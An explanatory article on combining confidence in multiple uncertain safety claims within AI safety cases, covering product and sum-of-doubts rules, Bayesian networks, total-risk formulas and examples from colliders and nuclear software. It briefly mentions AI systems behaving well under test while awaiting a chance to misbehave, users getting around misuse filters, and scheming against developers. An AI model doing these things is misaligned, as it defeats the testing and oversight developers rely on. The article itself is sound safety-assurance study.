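# Deciding on the basis of several safety claims, each of which may be wrong

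## What is a decision that rests on several uncertain safety claims?

A company deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or whether to leave one running, cannot directly observe that the system is safe. It relies on statements it believes, such as that the tests would have caught a dangerous fault or that nobody outside the company can access the system's inner workings. These are safety claims, statements about a system's safety that are either true or false. The company may have good grounds for every claim without being certain of any. Safety engineers have worked on how to build confidence in such claims, and moral philosophers have worked on how to choose when a choice puts people at risk.

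More testing cannot remove the need for claims when the possible harm is very large. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use the example of passenger aircraft, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If engineers run a system for some number of hours, see no failure, and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. Establishing the aircraft rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because they also know how the developers designed and checked the system and which hazards they looked for. All of that knowledge comes in the form of claims, some of which could be wrong.

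### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety case organizes the claims into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as a board of directors or a regulator use it to decide whether to proceed. The burden of proof is on the developer, so readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

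Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that carmakers, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. In those industries, the case is supposed to be kept up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service, so it informs decisions about whether to keep a system running as well as whether to launch it. Critics have long complained that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners think they do. AI developers are still some way from the standard of the older industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

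Inside a safety case the claims form a hierarchy. At the top stands the top claim, the conclusion that the whole argument is meant to establish, usually that the risk is acceptable. Below it stand subclaims, which are safety claims that support another safety claim. At the bottom lies evidence, such as test results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take as their example an argument that an AI system is too weak to be of much use to computer criminals. Its upper part looks like this, with the evidence and the last line added for illustration:

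- **Top claim:** deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **Subclaim:** the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks.
    - *Evidence:* results of tests on conventional attacks.
  - **Subclaim:** the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
    - *Evidence:* results of tests that look for new kinds of attack.
  - **Side-claim:** conventional attacks and new kinds of attack cover all the cyber risk there is.

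The side-claim is easy to leave out, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the subclaims and the side-claim together logically guarantee the claim above them. Without the side-claim, both subclaims could be true while a third kind of cyber risk made the top claim false. An argument that goes through a system's hazards one by one needs a similar side-claim, that the developers have identified all the hazards. Feakins and colleagues find another gap in the published template for this cyber argument. Its second subclaim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

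### Moral claims

Discussions of these decisions also use the word "claim" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. A safety claim is a statement that evidence can show to be false, such as "the access controls hold." A moral claim is a person's ground for demanding that a decision spare them a harm. For example, a patient who will die unless a hospital's AI system keeps running has a moral claim against shutting it down. A moral claim can be strong or weak, and a decision either satisfies it or doesn't.

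This second use comes from ethics. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposed a principle for choosing which group of people to help when not everyone can be helped. As *On Limited Aggregation* summarises it, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would be without help. On some views, a claim's strength also depends on probability, so a person facing a one-in-a-million risk of death has a much weaker claim than a person facing certain death.

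Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a case in which such claims compete. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that would halve, from one in a million, the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country of 100 million. On average the research saves 50 lives and the treatment ten, yet each patient has far more at stake than any one citizen does. (Curran mostly writes "complaint" where others write "claim".)

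Rules for weighing moral claims under risk come in two main kinds. An ex ante rule judges an option by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An ex post rule judges an option by the harms people would suffer in its possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be.

### Confidence, doubt and expected value

Confidence in a safety claim is the probability that someone assigns to it being true. Doubt is one minus confidence, as in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building safety cases. A developer who is 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults has 5% doubt.

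Probability in this sense measures a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes it from physical probability, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a given time. The difference matters because many safety claims concern facts that are already settled. The developer's list of hazards, for example, is either complete or not. The 95 per cent figure describes how sure the developer is, and two well-informed people may reasonably give different figures.

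A safety claim may itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the confidence someone has in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the situation to weather forecasting. A forecaster whose predictions of sunny days turn out wrong one time in 20 can say that tomorrow will probably be sunny and add that he is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the reliability of his forecasting and is separate from any likelihood stated in the forecast. Similarly, a safety argument can claim that "the chance of an accident is below one in 100,000", and someone may hold that claim with 99% confidence or with 60%. Developers have some room to trade one figure against the other. A bold claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, will usually warrant less confidence than a modest one that sets an upper limit on the probability of serious harm.

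A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the chance that a die shows one is 1/6, but given that it shows an odd number, the chance is 1/3. Two safety claims are independent if learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Claims about the same system are often not independent. If a single hurried team built both the misuse filters and the access controls, finding a hole in the filters is a reason to worry about the controls.

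The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea, which it calls expected utility, with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walk is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it at home has an expected value of 4, so a walker who goes by expected value takes it. When the outcomes are deaths, the same calculation gives the expected number of deaths, which may be a number that cannot occur. If there is a one-in-ten chance that 50 people will die and otherwise nobody will, the expected number of deaths is five.

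### An invented example: run the system or pause it

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer must decide whether to run an AI system for another year or pause it. Running it will save 500 patients who would otherwise die, but it might also cause an accident that would kill one million people at once. Pausing it rules out the accident, but the 500 patients will die.

The developer's top claim is that the risk of running the system for the year is acceptable. The argument for it holds only if four safety claims are all true.

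| Safety claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tendencies would have shown up in testing | 99% | 1% |
| The misuse filters work | 99% | 1% |
| The access controls hold | 99% | 1% |
| The list of hazards is complete | 95% | 5% |

The chance of the accident during the year is 1 in 100,000 if all four claims are true and 1 in 100 if any of them is false.

The literature on real systems contains claims like these, along with reasons to doubt them. In *Safety Cases*, an early framework for advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss the possibility that a system behaves well under test while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, which would defeat the claim about testing. They also note that some dangerous inputs may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. Filters can fail because users keep finding new ways around them.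 The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues think the specialists a developer employs to attack its own system are unlikely to identify every strategy that could cause a disaster, and they cite an older complaint that safety arguments often omit important dangers without the evaluators noticing. This is some reason to give the fourth claim the lowest figure in the table.

A real decision-maker is unlikely to have figures this tidy. Outside reviewers of a recent Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly working against its developers), found no analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), recommends that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case they consider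 weakest. Cotra (2026) complains more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on part of a safety case and found it hard, though they thought the attempt improved the case.

Even with exact figures, "acceptable" in the top claim needs a threshold. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period, and add that worse catastrophes should have lower limits. In a sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. The invented system fails both limits if any of the four claims is false. If all four are true, its risk is well below the looser limit but still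 a hundred times the stricter one.

Comparing expected deaths does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on whether all four claims are true. If they are, running the system means ten expected deaths from the accident, while pausing means 500 certain deaths. If one of the claims is false, running the system means 10,000 expected deaths. The developer does not know which case holds and has only the percentages in the table to go on.

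A manager might accept each of the four claims in the table, since each is very probably true, and still hesitate over the conclusion. How likely is it that at least one claim is false, and does the answer change if the claims tend to fail together? Is a doubt of 1% small enough to ignore? How much of the total risk comes from the cases in which the argument is wrong? How large would a doubt have to be before pausing became the better choice, and what should the developer do if nobody can measure that doubt? If the system stops, the 500 patients will certainly die. If it runs, each of the million people faces only a small risk, but they share it, so either all of them will die or none will. Whose moral claims should prevail? If the developer runs the system and someone finds a fault in the filters halfway through the year, should the system still be running the next morning?

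## How do doubts about separate claims combine?

The developer in the invented example is 99% confident in each of three safety claims and 95% confident in the fourth, and its argument holds only if all four are true. Its confidence that all four are true should be between 92% and 95%, depending on whether the claims tend to be false together. Other arguments need different rules for combining confidence. Two claims may back each other up, so that the argument still holds if one is false, or each claim may cover a different situation. Choosing the wrong rule can distort the result far more than an error in any single figure.

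### When the argument needs every claim

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability that the first is true, multiplied by the probability that the second is true given the first. This is the chain rule. If the claims are independent, the developer can simply multiply the two confidences. The same reasoning extends to any number of claims. For the example, this product rule gives

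0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.922.

The developer is then 92.2% confident that all four claims are true. The other 7.8% is the probability of argument failure, the event that at least one claim the argument needs is false. (How much that adds to the total risk is a separate calculation.)

If the claims are not independent, the product rule may give the wrong probability that they are all true, but that probability still has upper and lower bounds. Imagine 100 equally likely scenarios. In one the tests have missed a harmful tendency, in one the misuse filters do not work, in one the access controls do not hold, and in five the list of hazards is incomplete. If none of these failures coincide, eight scenarios contain a false claim and 92 do not. Any overlap lowers the count of eight, because a scenario with two false claims is counted only once. If the first three failures all occur in scenarios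 where the list is also incomplete, only five scenarios contain a false claim. There cannot be fewer, because an incomplete list is enough to break the argument by itself.

The general result, which holds under any dependence between the claims, is

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ confidence that all the claims are true ≤ lowest single confidence.

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. If the doubts add up to more than one, the lower bound is zero. Safety engineers call the lower bound the "sum of doubts". It is exact when no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as exact when the failures are independent.

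If the claims tend to fail together, the probability that all four hold is therefore closer to 95%. The bounds take the confidence in each claim as given, so a shared weakness makes the failures overlap and leaves fewer scenarios in which at least one claim fails. In practice, learning that one hurried team built both the filters and the access controls would also be a reason to lower the confidence in each, and that would usually matter more.

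### How much confidence each part needs

The bounds in the example are close together because the claims are few and the doubts small, but real arguments have more parts. Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of their cyber case, the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The fragment has seven uncertain parts: three findings from evidence, a side-claim attached to each, and another side-claim that joins them. If all seven are equally strong, each needs about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the top claim. Adding the doubts gives a requirement of 99.29%, and multiplying the confidences gives 99.27%, so assuming independence makes little difference at this level. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment, which is a small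 piece of a full case.

A full case is much more demanding. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) gives the sizes of six published cases, which contain about 110 items of evidence on average. If an argument needed all 110 items and nothing else in it were open to doubt, 95% confidence in the top claim would require about 99.95% confidence in each item. Such a figure seems very hard to defend for a judgement about, say, how attackers will behave next year.

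Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both the product and the sum of doubts, but in August 2025 they withdrew the recommendation for general use. One reason was that, under either rule, confidence in the top claim depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, not on how they are arranged. Removing a whole branch, along with its evidence, raises the result. For the same reason, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a thorough case with many claims tends to score lower than a sketchy one. If the developer in the example deletes the claim about the list of hazards, the product rises from 92.2% to 97.0%, although the system has not changed and the list is no more complete.

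That last result comes from wrongly deleting the claim. The argument still needs the list to be complete, so leaving the claim out amounts to assuming it with 100% confidence. Before any calculation, Bloomfield and Rushby check that the subclaims guarantee the conclusion, which should expose the gap. When every claim is needed, a low product is the correct answer, but the two rules give wrong answers when an argument offers more support than it needs.

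### Claims that back each other up

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now choose the rule according to why a claim has several subclaims. They use the term "concern" for a specific scenario in which a claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some of the concerns about the parent claim it supports, and an assessor bases confidence in the parent claim on how much of the total concern the subclaims eliminate together.

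The first example is the claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but that a fault might trigger. Engineers can look for such code by testing the program and by static analysis, which examines the program without running it. Suppose testing alone would justify 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis alone would justify 90%. The claim is in doubt only where both methods fail. If they fail independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts, 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

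Because the result depends heavily on independence, Bloomfield and Rushby add a side-claim that the two methods are different enough, and multiply the result by the confidence in that side-claim. At 90% confidence in the side-claim, 99.5% falls to 89.5%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing would justify by itself, and adding a second check should not leave the developer worse off. The multiplication treats confidence as zero if the side-claim is false, even though the developer would still have the testing. If testing still justifies 95% confidence in that case, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

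The fallback to 95% is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby call containment, where one subclaim eliminates only concerns that the other has already eliminated. The weaker subclaim then adds nothing, so confidence in the parent claim is the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build an argument like this on purpose, but the higher figure is a useful lower bound when nobody can justify assuming independence.

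The overlap between two lines of support matters most when both are weak. Suppose each of two subclaims gives the developer 49% confidence. Those figures alone don't determine the total confidence, which also depends on which concerns each subclaim eliminates. The total is 49% if they eliminate exactly the same concerns, 74% if they are independent (because the remaining doubt is 51% × 51%, or about 26%), and 98% if they eliminate entirely separate concerns.

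Dependence between doubts can matter even when each claim is strong. Take two claims with a doubt of 1% each. If an argument needs both, its chance of failure is between 1% and 2%, whatever the dependence. If it needs only one, it fails only when both are false, and the chance of that is anywhere from zero to 1%. Assuming independence gives 0.01%, which could be a hundred times too low. A developer who relies on several layers of protection therefore has much more reason to worry about common causes of failure than one whose argument needs every claim.

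### Claims that cover different situations or build on each other

An argument may also divide the possible situations among its subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards, in which one subclaim covers hazard 1 occurring alone, another covers hazard 2 alone, and a third covers everything else, including both at once. They suppose that 60% of the risk belongs to the first situation, 30% to the second and 10% to the third, and that confidence in the matching subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is

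0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

They then multiply by 99%, their confidence in the side-claim that the three situations are separate and leave nothing out, and get 89.6%.

The weighted average, 90.5%, is correct if exactly one of the situations will arise and the parent claim is only that the system will cope with whichever one it is. Many safety claims are broader. A system that runs for a year may meet every hazard on the list, and the claim that it will get through the year safely may require all three subclaims to be true. In that case, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures, and could be as low as 65%.

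In other arguments, the subclaims describe steps that must succeed one after another. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the fragment from Barrett and colleagues, in which the developer promises to withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. Monitoring must detect a new kind of attack within one day, then staff must update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. The illustrative confidences in these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of 21.8%. Adding the doubts instead gives 115%, which leaves an overall confidence of zero.

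Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact here because they read each figure as conditional, so 81% is the confidence in a timely update given that monitoring has detected the attack. The product then follows from the chain rule, without assuming independence. If the assessors had estimated each step on its own, we could conclude only that the combined confidence is between zero and 48%. It could be far from the product, since the same people and budget may serve all three steps, as Barrett and colleagues note. Anyone who collects such figures should therefore ask for conditional ones.

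The table below applies all these rules to three subclaims, using Bloomfield and Rushby's confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The row for the lowest confidence is an addition, and the weighted average replaces a misprinted 86.5%.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, no two false together | One minus the sum of doubts | 55% |
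| All needed, independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
| All needed, each building on the last (89% for the second given the first, 95% for the third given both) | Chain rule | 76.1% |
| All needed, failures overlapping as much as possible | Lowest confidence | 80% |
| Exactly one applies (weights of 50%, 20% and 30%) | Weighted average | 86% |
| Any one is enough, complete overlap | Highest confidence | 90% |
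| Any one is enough, independent | One minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

### Can a good average hide a bad claim?

Doubts about this kind of arithmetic predate the new rules. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. They reproduced the inventors' worked examples where they could, then changed some of the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. Every technique with a convincing example that they could reproduce gave implausible results in at least one case.

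Averaging confidence over several claims can hide a weak one. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards in which the evidence about one was worthless, because someone had given the proof-checking software the wrong premises. The technique they were testing averages over the hazards, and its score for the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. Similarly, if 19 claims have 99% confidence and a twentieth has 5%, the plain average is 94%, although the chance that all twenty are true is at most 5%.

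The combined score can also depend on how an author divides up the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the critique, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, with no new evidence. Graydon and Holloway also did the reverse, merging 19 well-controlled hazards into one, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure looks like an arithmetical error, since the formula gives about 0.56, but even that is a large change for a relabelling.

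The third case concerns the list of hazards. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, one technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, it still gave 86.4%. They point out that nobody who completely distrusted a hazard analysis would be that confident in the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer each objection. They say the worthless claim would never enter the calculation, because their method requires reviewers to judge every claim true beforehand, though this requirement raises problems of its own. They call the splitting example contrived, because they think arguments usually divide at natural points and confidence in the parts will adjust. If engineers divide one test campaign into ten, for example, each small campaign justifies less confidence than the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the hazard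 list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the other subclaims, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in the top claim, 99.9% gives 89.9%, and 0.1% gives 0.09%.

The answer about the list of hazards works, because multiplication makes the result depend on the list as heavily as it should.

The answer about the worthless claim works only for claims that are plainly bad, because a reviewer who would reject a claim at 5% might well accept one at 80%. If that claim is averaged with 19 others at 99%, the result is 98%. But if the conclusion needs all twenty claims, the true figure is at most 80%, and about 66% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to claims that are true but weakly supported. Readers will notice those claims if they look at the separate figures, but the average at the top hides them.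 In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own diagrams, confidences of 97%, 99% and 92% combine to give 96%, which is higher than the weakest of the three. The invented developer would get 98% by averaging its four claims, a doubt of 2%, when the real doubt is at least 5%.

Their answer about splitting is the weakest of the three. A tenth of the evidence does justify less confidence than all of it, but an author can also split what a claim asserts, and then each part deserves at least as much confidence as the whole. If the developer is 95% confident that it has controlled all of ten hazards, it must be at least 95% confident about each one. To keep the plain average at 72.5% after the split, confidence in each part would have to drop to about 75%, and nothing about the split justifies that. A better remedy is to divide the weight along with the claim. If the original subclaim carried half the weight,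 its ten parts should carry a twentieth each, and the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway had considered this, and noted that wherever authors supplied weights for an argument over hazards, the weights were equal and came with no other guidance on choosing them.

So averaging is a poor default and should be used only in arguments where the situations really are alternatives. Graydon and Holloway also found hardly any evidence that people who use these techniques get trustworthy figures, and better formulas cannot fix this broader problem. They suggested checking whether different assessors reach similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby give worked examples of their new method but no trial of either kind.

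### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer methods

When claims depend on each other in complicated ways, none of the simple rules fits. A Bayesian network, also called a Bayesian belief network, describes the dependence in a diagram, with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows showing which facts influence which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the facts that influence it, and software calculates the other probabilities from these tables.

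Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the team rushed its work. If it did, the filter claim and the access-control claim each have a 9.1% chance of being false. If it did not, each has a 0.1% chance. On average, the doubt about each claim is still 1%, as in the example. But the chance that both are false is now 0.083%, about eight times the 0.01% that independence would give. The chance that at least one is false is 1.92%, only slightly below the 1.99% under independence. If someone finds that the filters do not work, the doubt about the access controls should rise from 1% to 8.3%.

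Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks for the steps of an argument whose subclaims have complex dependencies. Their software testing example draws attention to the test oracle, the standard for deciding whether the program's output is correct. If the oracle is poor, a faulty program may pass. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly for what it teaches about the relationships. They also warn that software cannot build the network from a safety argument, because the argument does not record how its subclaims depend on each other. The technique whose results hardly depended on the list of hazards used a standard network template.

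Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. It can therefore distinguish a claim with evenly balanced evidence from a claim with no evidence, which a single probability cannot do. For instance, an assessor might assign 60% to a claim being true and 10% to its being false, and leave 30% open. The "belief" in the claim is then 60%, and its "plausibility", 100% minus the belief that it is false, is 90%. Researchers have proposed many rival rules for combining assessments from several sources, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the variety as a sign that nobody has settled how to do it. They also think that these methods try to judge whether an argument is logically sound and how strong it is at the same time, and that the two are better judged separately.

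*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, a related system that also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It assigns an operation to every link in an argument, so that an assessor can carry opinions from the evidence to the top claim. One operation applies where a claim needs all its subclaims, another where any one is enough, and a third where several sources bear on the same claim. The method also includes a separate opinion, for each step of reasoning, about whether the conclusion follows.

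In a small worked example by Herd and colleagues, every step of reasoning has 95% belief and 5% uncertainty. With no evidence, the top claim is 100% uncertain, which represents the lack of evidence better than 50% would. With mixed evidence, it gets 74% belief, 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 86%, because the small uncertainties in the reasoning accumulate, much as they do under the product rule. Herd and colleagues concede that several of their operations assume independent bodies of evidence, and that real arguments often break this assumption, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or the same AI model. Tests of a single AI system will often have this problem.

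These methods also take work. Diemert and Weber estimated how many decisions an assessor must make for an argument with about 350 parts, close to the average size of the published cases. Setting every value by hand takes 971 decisions with a typical Bayesian network method and 1,716 with a Dempster–Shafer method. If software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five, the numbers fall to 480 and 735, or roughly 14 and 26 hours. Their own method, Certus, lets assessors describe their level of belief in words instead of numbers. It takes about 13 hours with defaults, but over 10,000 decisions in the worst case.

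A day or two of work is not much for a decision about a dangerous system. But Diemert and Weber say the timings are guesses, and the timings assume an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. If an argument needs all its evidence, assessors would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99.95% in about five minutes.

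## How much risk comes from the chance that the safety argument is wrong?

The invented developer's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident depends on all four of its safety claims being true. If the claims are independent, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one is false. If any is false, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. The developer does not know which figure applies, so it should use an average of the two, weighted by how likely each is to apply.

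### The total-risk formula

If an accident happens, the argument either held or failed. It cannot have done both, so the probability of an accident is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. By the chain rule, each is the chance that the argument holds (or fails) multiplied by the chance of an accident given that it does. This gives

total risk = P(argument holds) × risk if it holds + P(argument fails) × risk if it fails.

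For the example, the total risk is

0.9218 × 0.00001 + 0.0782 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000791,

or about 1 in 1,260. Expected deaths from running the system rise from 10 to about 791.

The second term accounts for 782 of those 791 deaths. If the engineers refined their accident estimate until they could show zero risk when all four claims are true, expected deaths would fall only to 782. Halving the chance of argument failure would reduce them to about 400. The developer would do best to start with its list of hazards, because cutting the doubt about the list from 5% to 1% would reduce expected deaths to about 404, while removing all doubt about the misuse filters would leave about 698. Dependence between the claims matters less. The chance of argument failure could be anywhere from 5% to 8% depending on how the claims are related, which gives between 510 and 809 expected deaths.

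### Particle colliders

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. A report's estimate of a one in a billion chance of catastrophe assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The correction matters only when the stated risk is very low, since a stated risk of 10% might become 10.001%.

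Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the safety argument pushes the estimate up. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but practically any value other than one in a billion is higher.

Their test case was the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis, which had about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than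 a million times the estimated risk.

The cosmic-ray argument did contain a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. This supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts can easily miss a flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

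### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Given error rates in science and medicine, Ord and colleagues think it would be very bold to put the chance of a flaw in a collider safety argument much below one in 1,000. Journals formally retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions result from honest mistakes. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

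These rates are only a rough guide, because most rounding errors do not change a paper's conclusion. The formula is also valid only if "fails" means the same thing in the chance that the argument fails and in the risk if it does. If every error counts as a failure, failures are common, but the risk after one is usually close to the stated risk. Errors that invalidate the estimate are rarer and more dangerous. Combining the frequency of all errors with the danger of the invalidating ones would exaggerate the total risk.

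Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in three parts, because an argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for many problems even though it is not exactly right.

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats it.
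- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Separating the three helps because they need different checks. In the invented example, a missing hazard would be a fault in the model, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

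### A worst case from software engineering

In *Confidence*, the software engineers Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) derive a limit on total risk that requires no estimate of the risk if the safety argument is wrong. They consider systems that must act when called on, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system will not work when needed. An expert may be willing to say only that he has confidence 1 − x that this probability is below y. The limit is the highest overall chance of failure consistent with that statement.

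His statement leaves open how his belief is spread above and below y, so Bloomfield and colleagues assume the worst in both ranges. If the claim is true, the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is y. If the claim is false, the system fails every time. The average is

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the total-risk formula with the risk after failure set to 100%.

For example, suppose the expert is 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Then x is 0.01, y is 0.0001, and the worst-case chance of failure is 0.010099, or about 1 in 99, almost all of which comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To guarantee a failure rate of one in 1,000 from the same claim, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident. A guarantee of one in 100,000 would need more than 99.999% confidence in a stronger claim, and Bloomfield and colleagues think nobody would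 believe an expert who claimed to be that confident.

The average can be far worse than the most likely value even without such extreme assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet their judgements implied an average failure rate of about one in 100.

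Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the result further in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), with a real decision in mind. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and after a review of the whole plant the regulators accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain. Under the bound, they would need to be 99.91% confident of the stricter figure to do so.

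Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too pessimistic to be useful in practice on its own, but it falls quickly once the system has worked a few times. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands (0.05%), the worst-case chance of failure starts at 1.05%. It drops to 0.30% after one success, 0.085% after ten and 0.057% after 50. These figures assume that the demands are typical of real use and that observers would notice any failure.

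The improvement is fast because the original worst case was a system that always fails, and a single success rules that out. Success is much weaker evidence when the possible failure is a rare catastrophe. If the invented system runs for a year without an accident, the probability that one of the four claims is false falls only from 7.82% to 7.75%, because even with a false claim the system would get through the year 99 times in 100.

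### What a second argument adds

More evidence of the same kind cannot remove doubt about the assumptions behind it. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a test in which a protection system handles 4,603 demands without failing. If the demands were realistic, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But if there is a 1% chance that they were unrealistic, the doubt about this claim could be about 2%, and more tests of the same kind could not guarantee a doubt below 1%.

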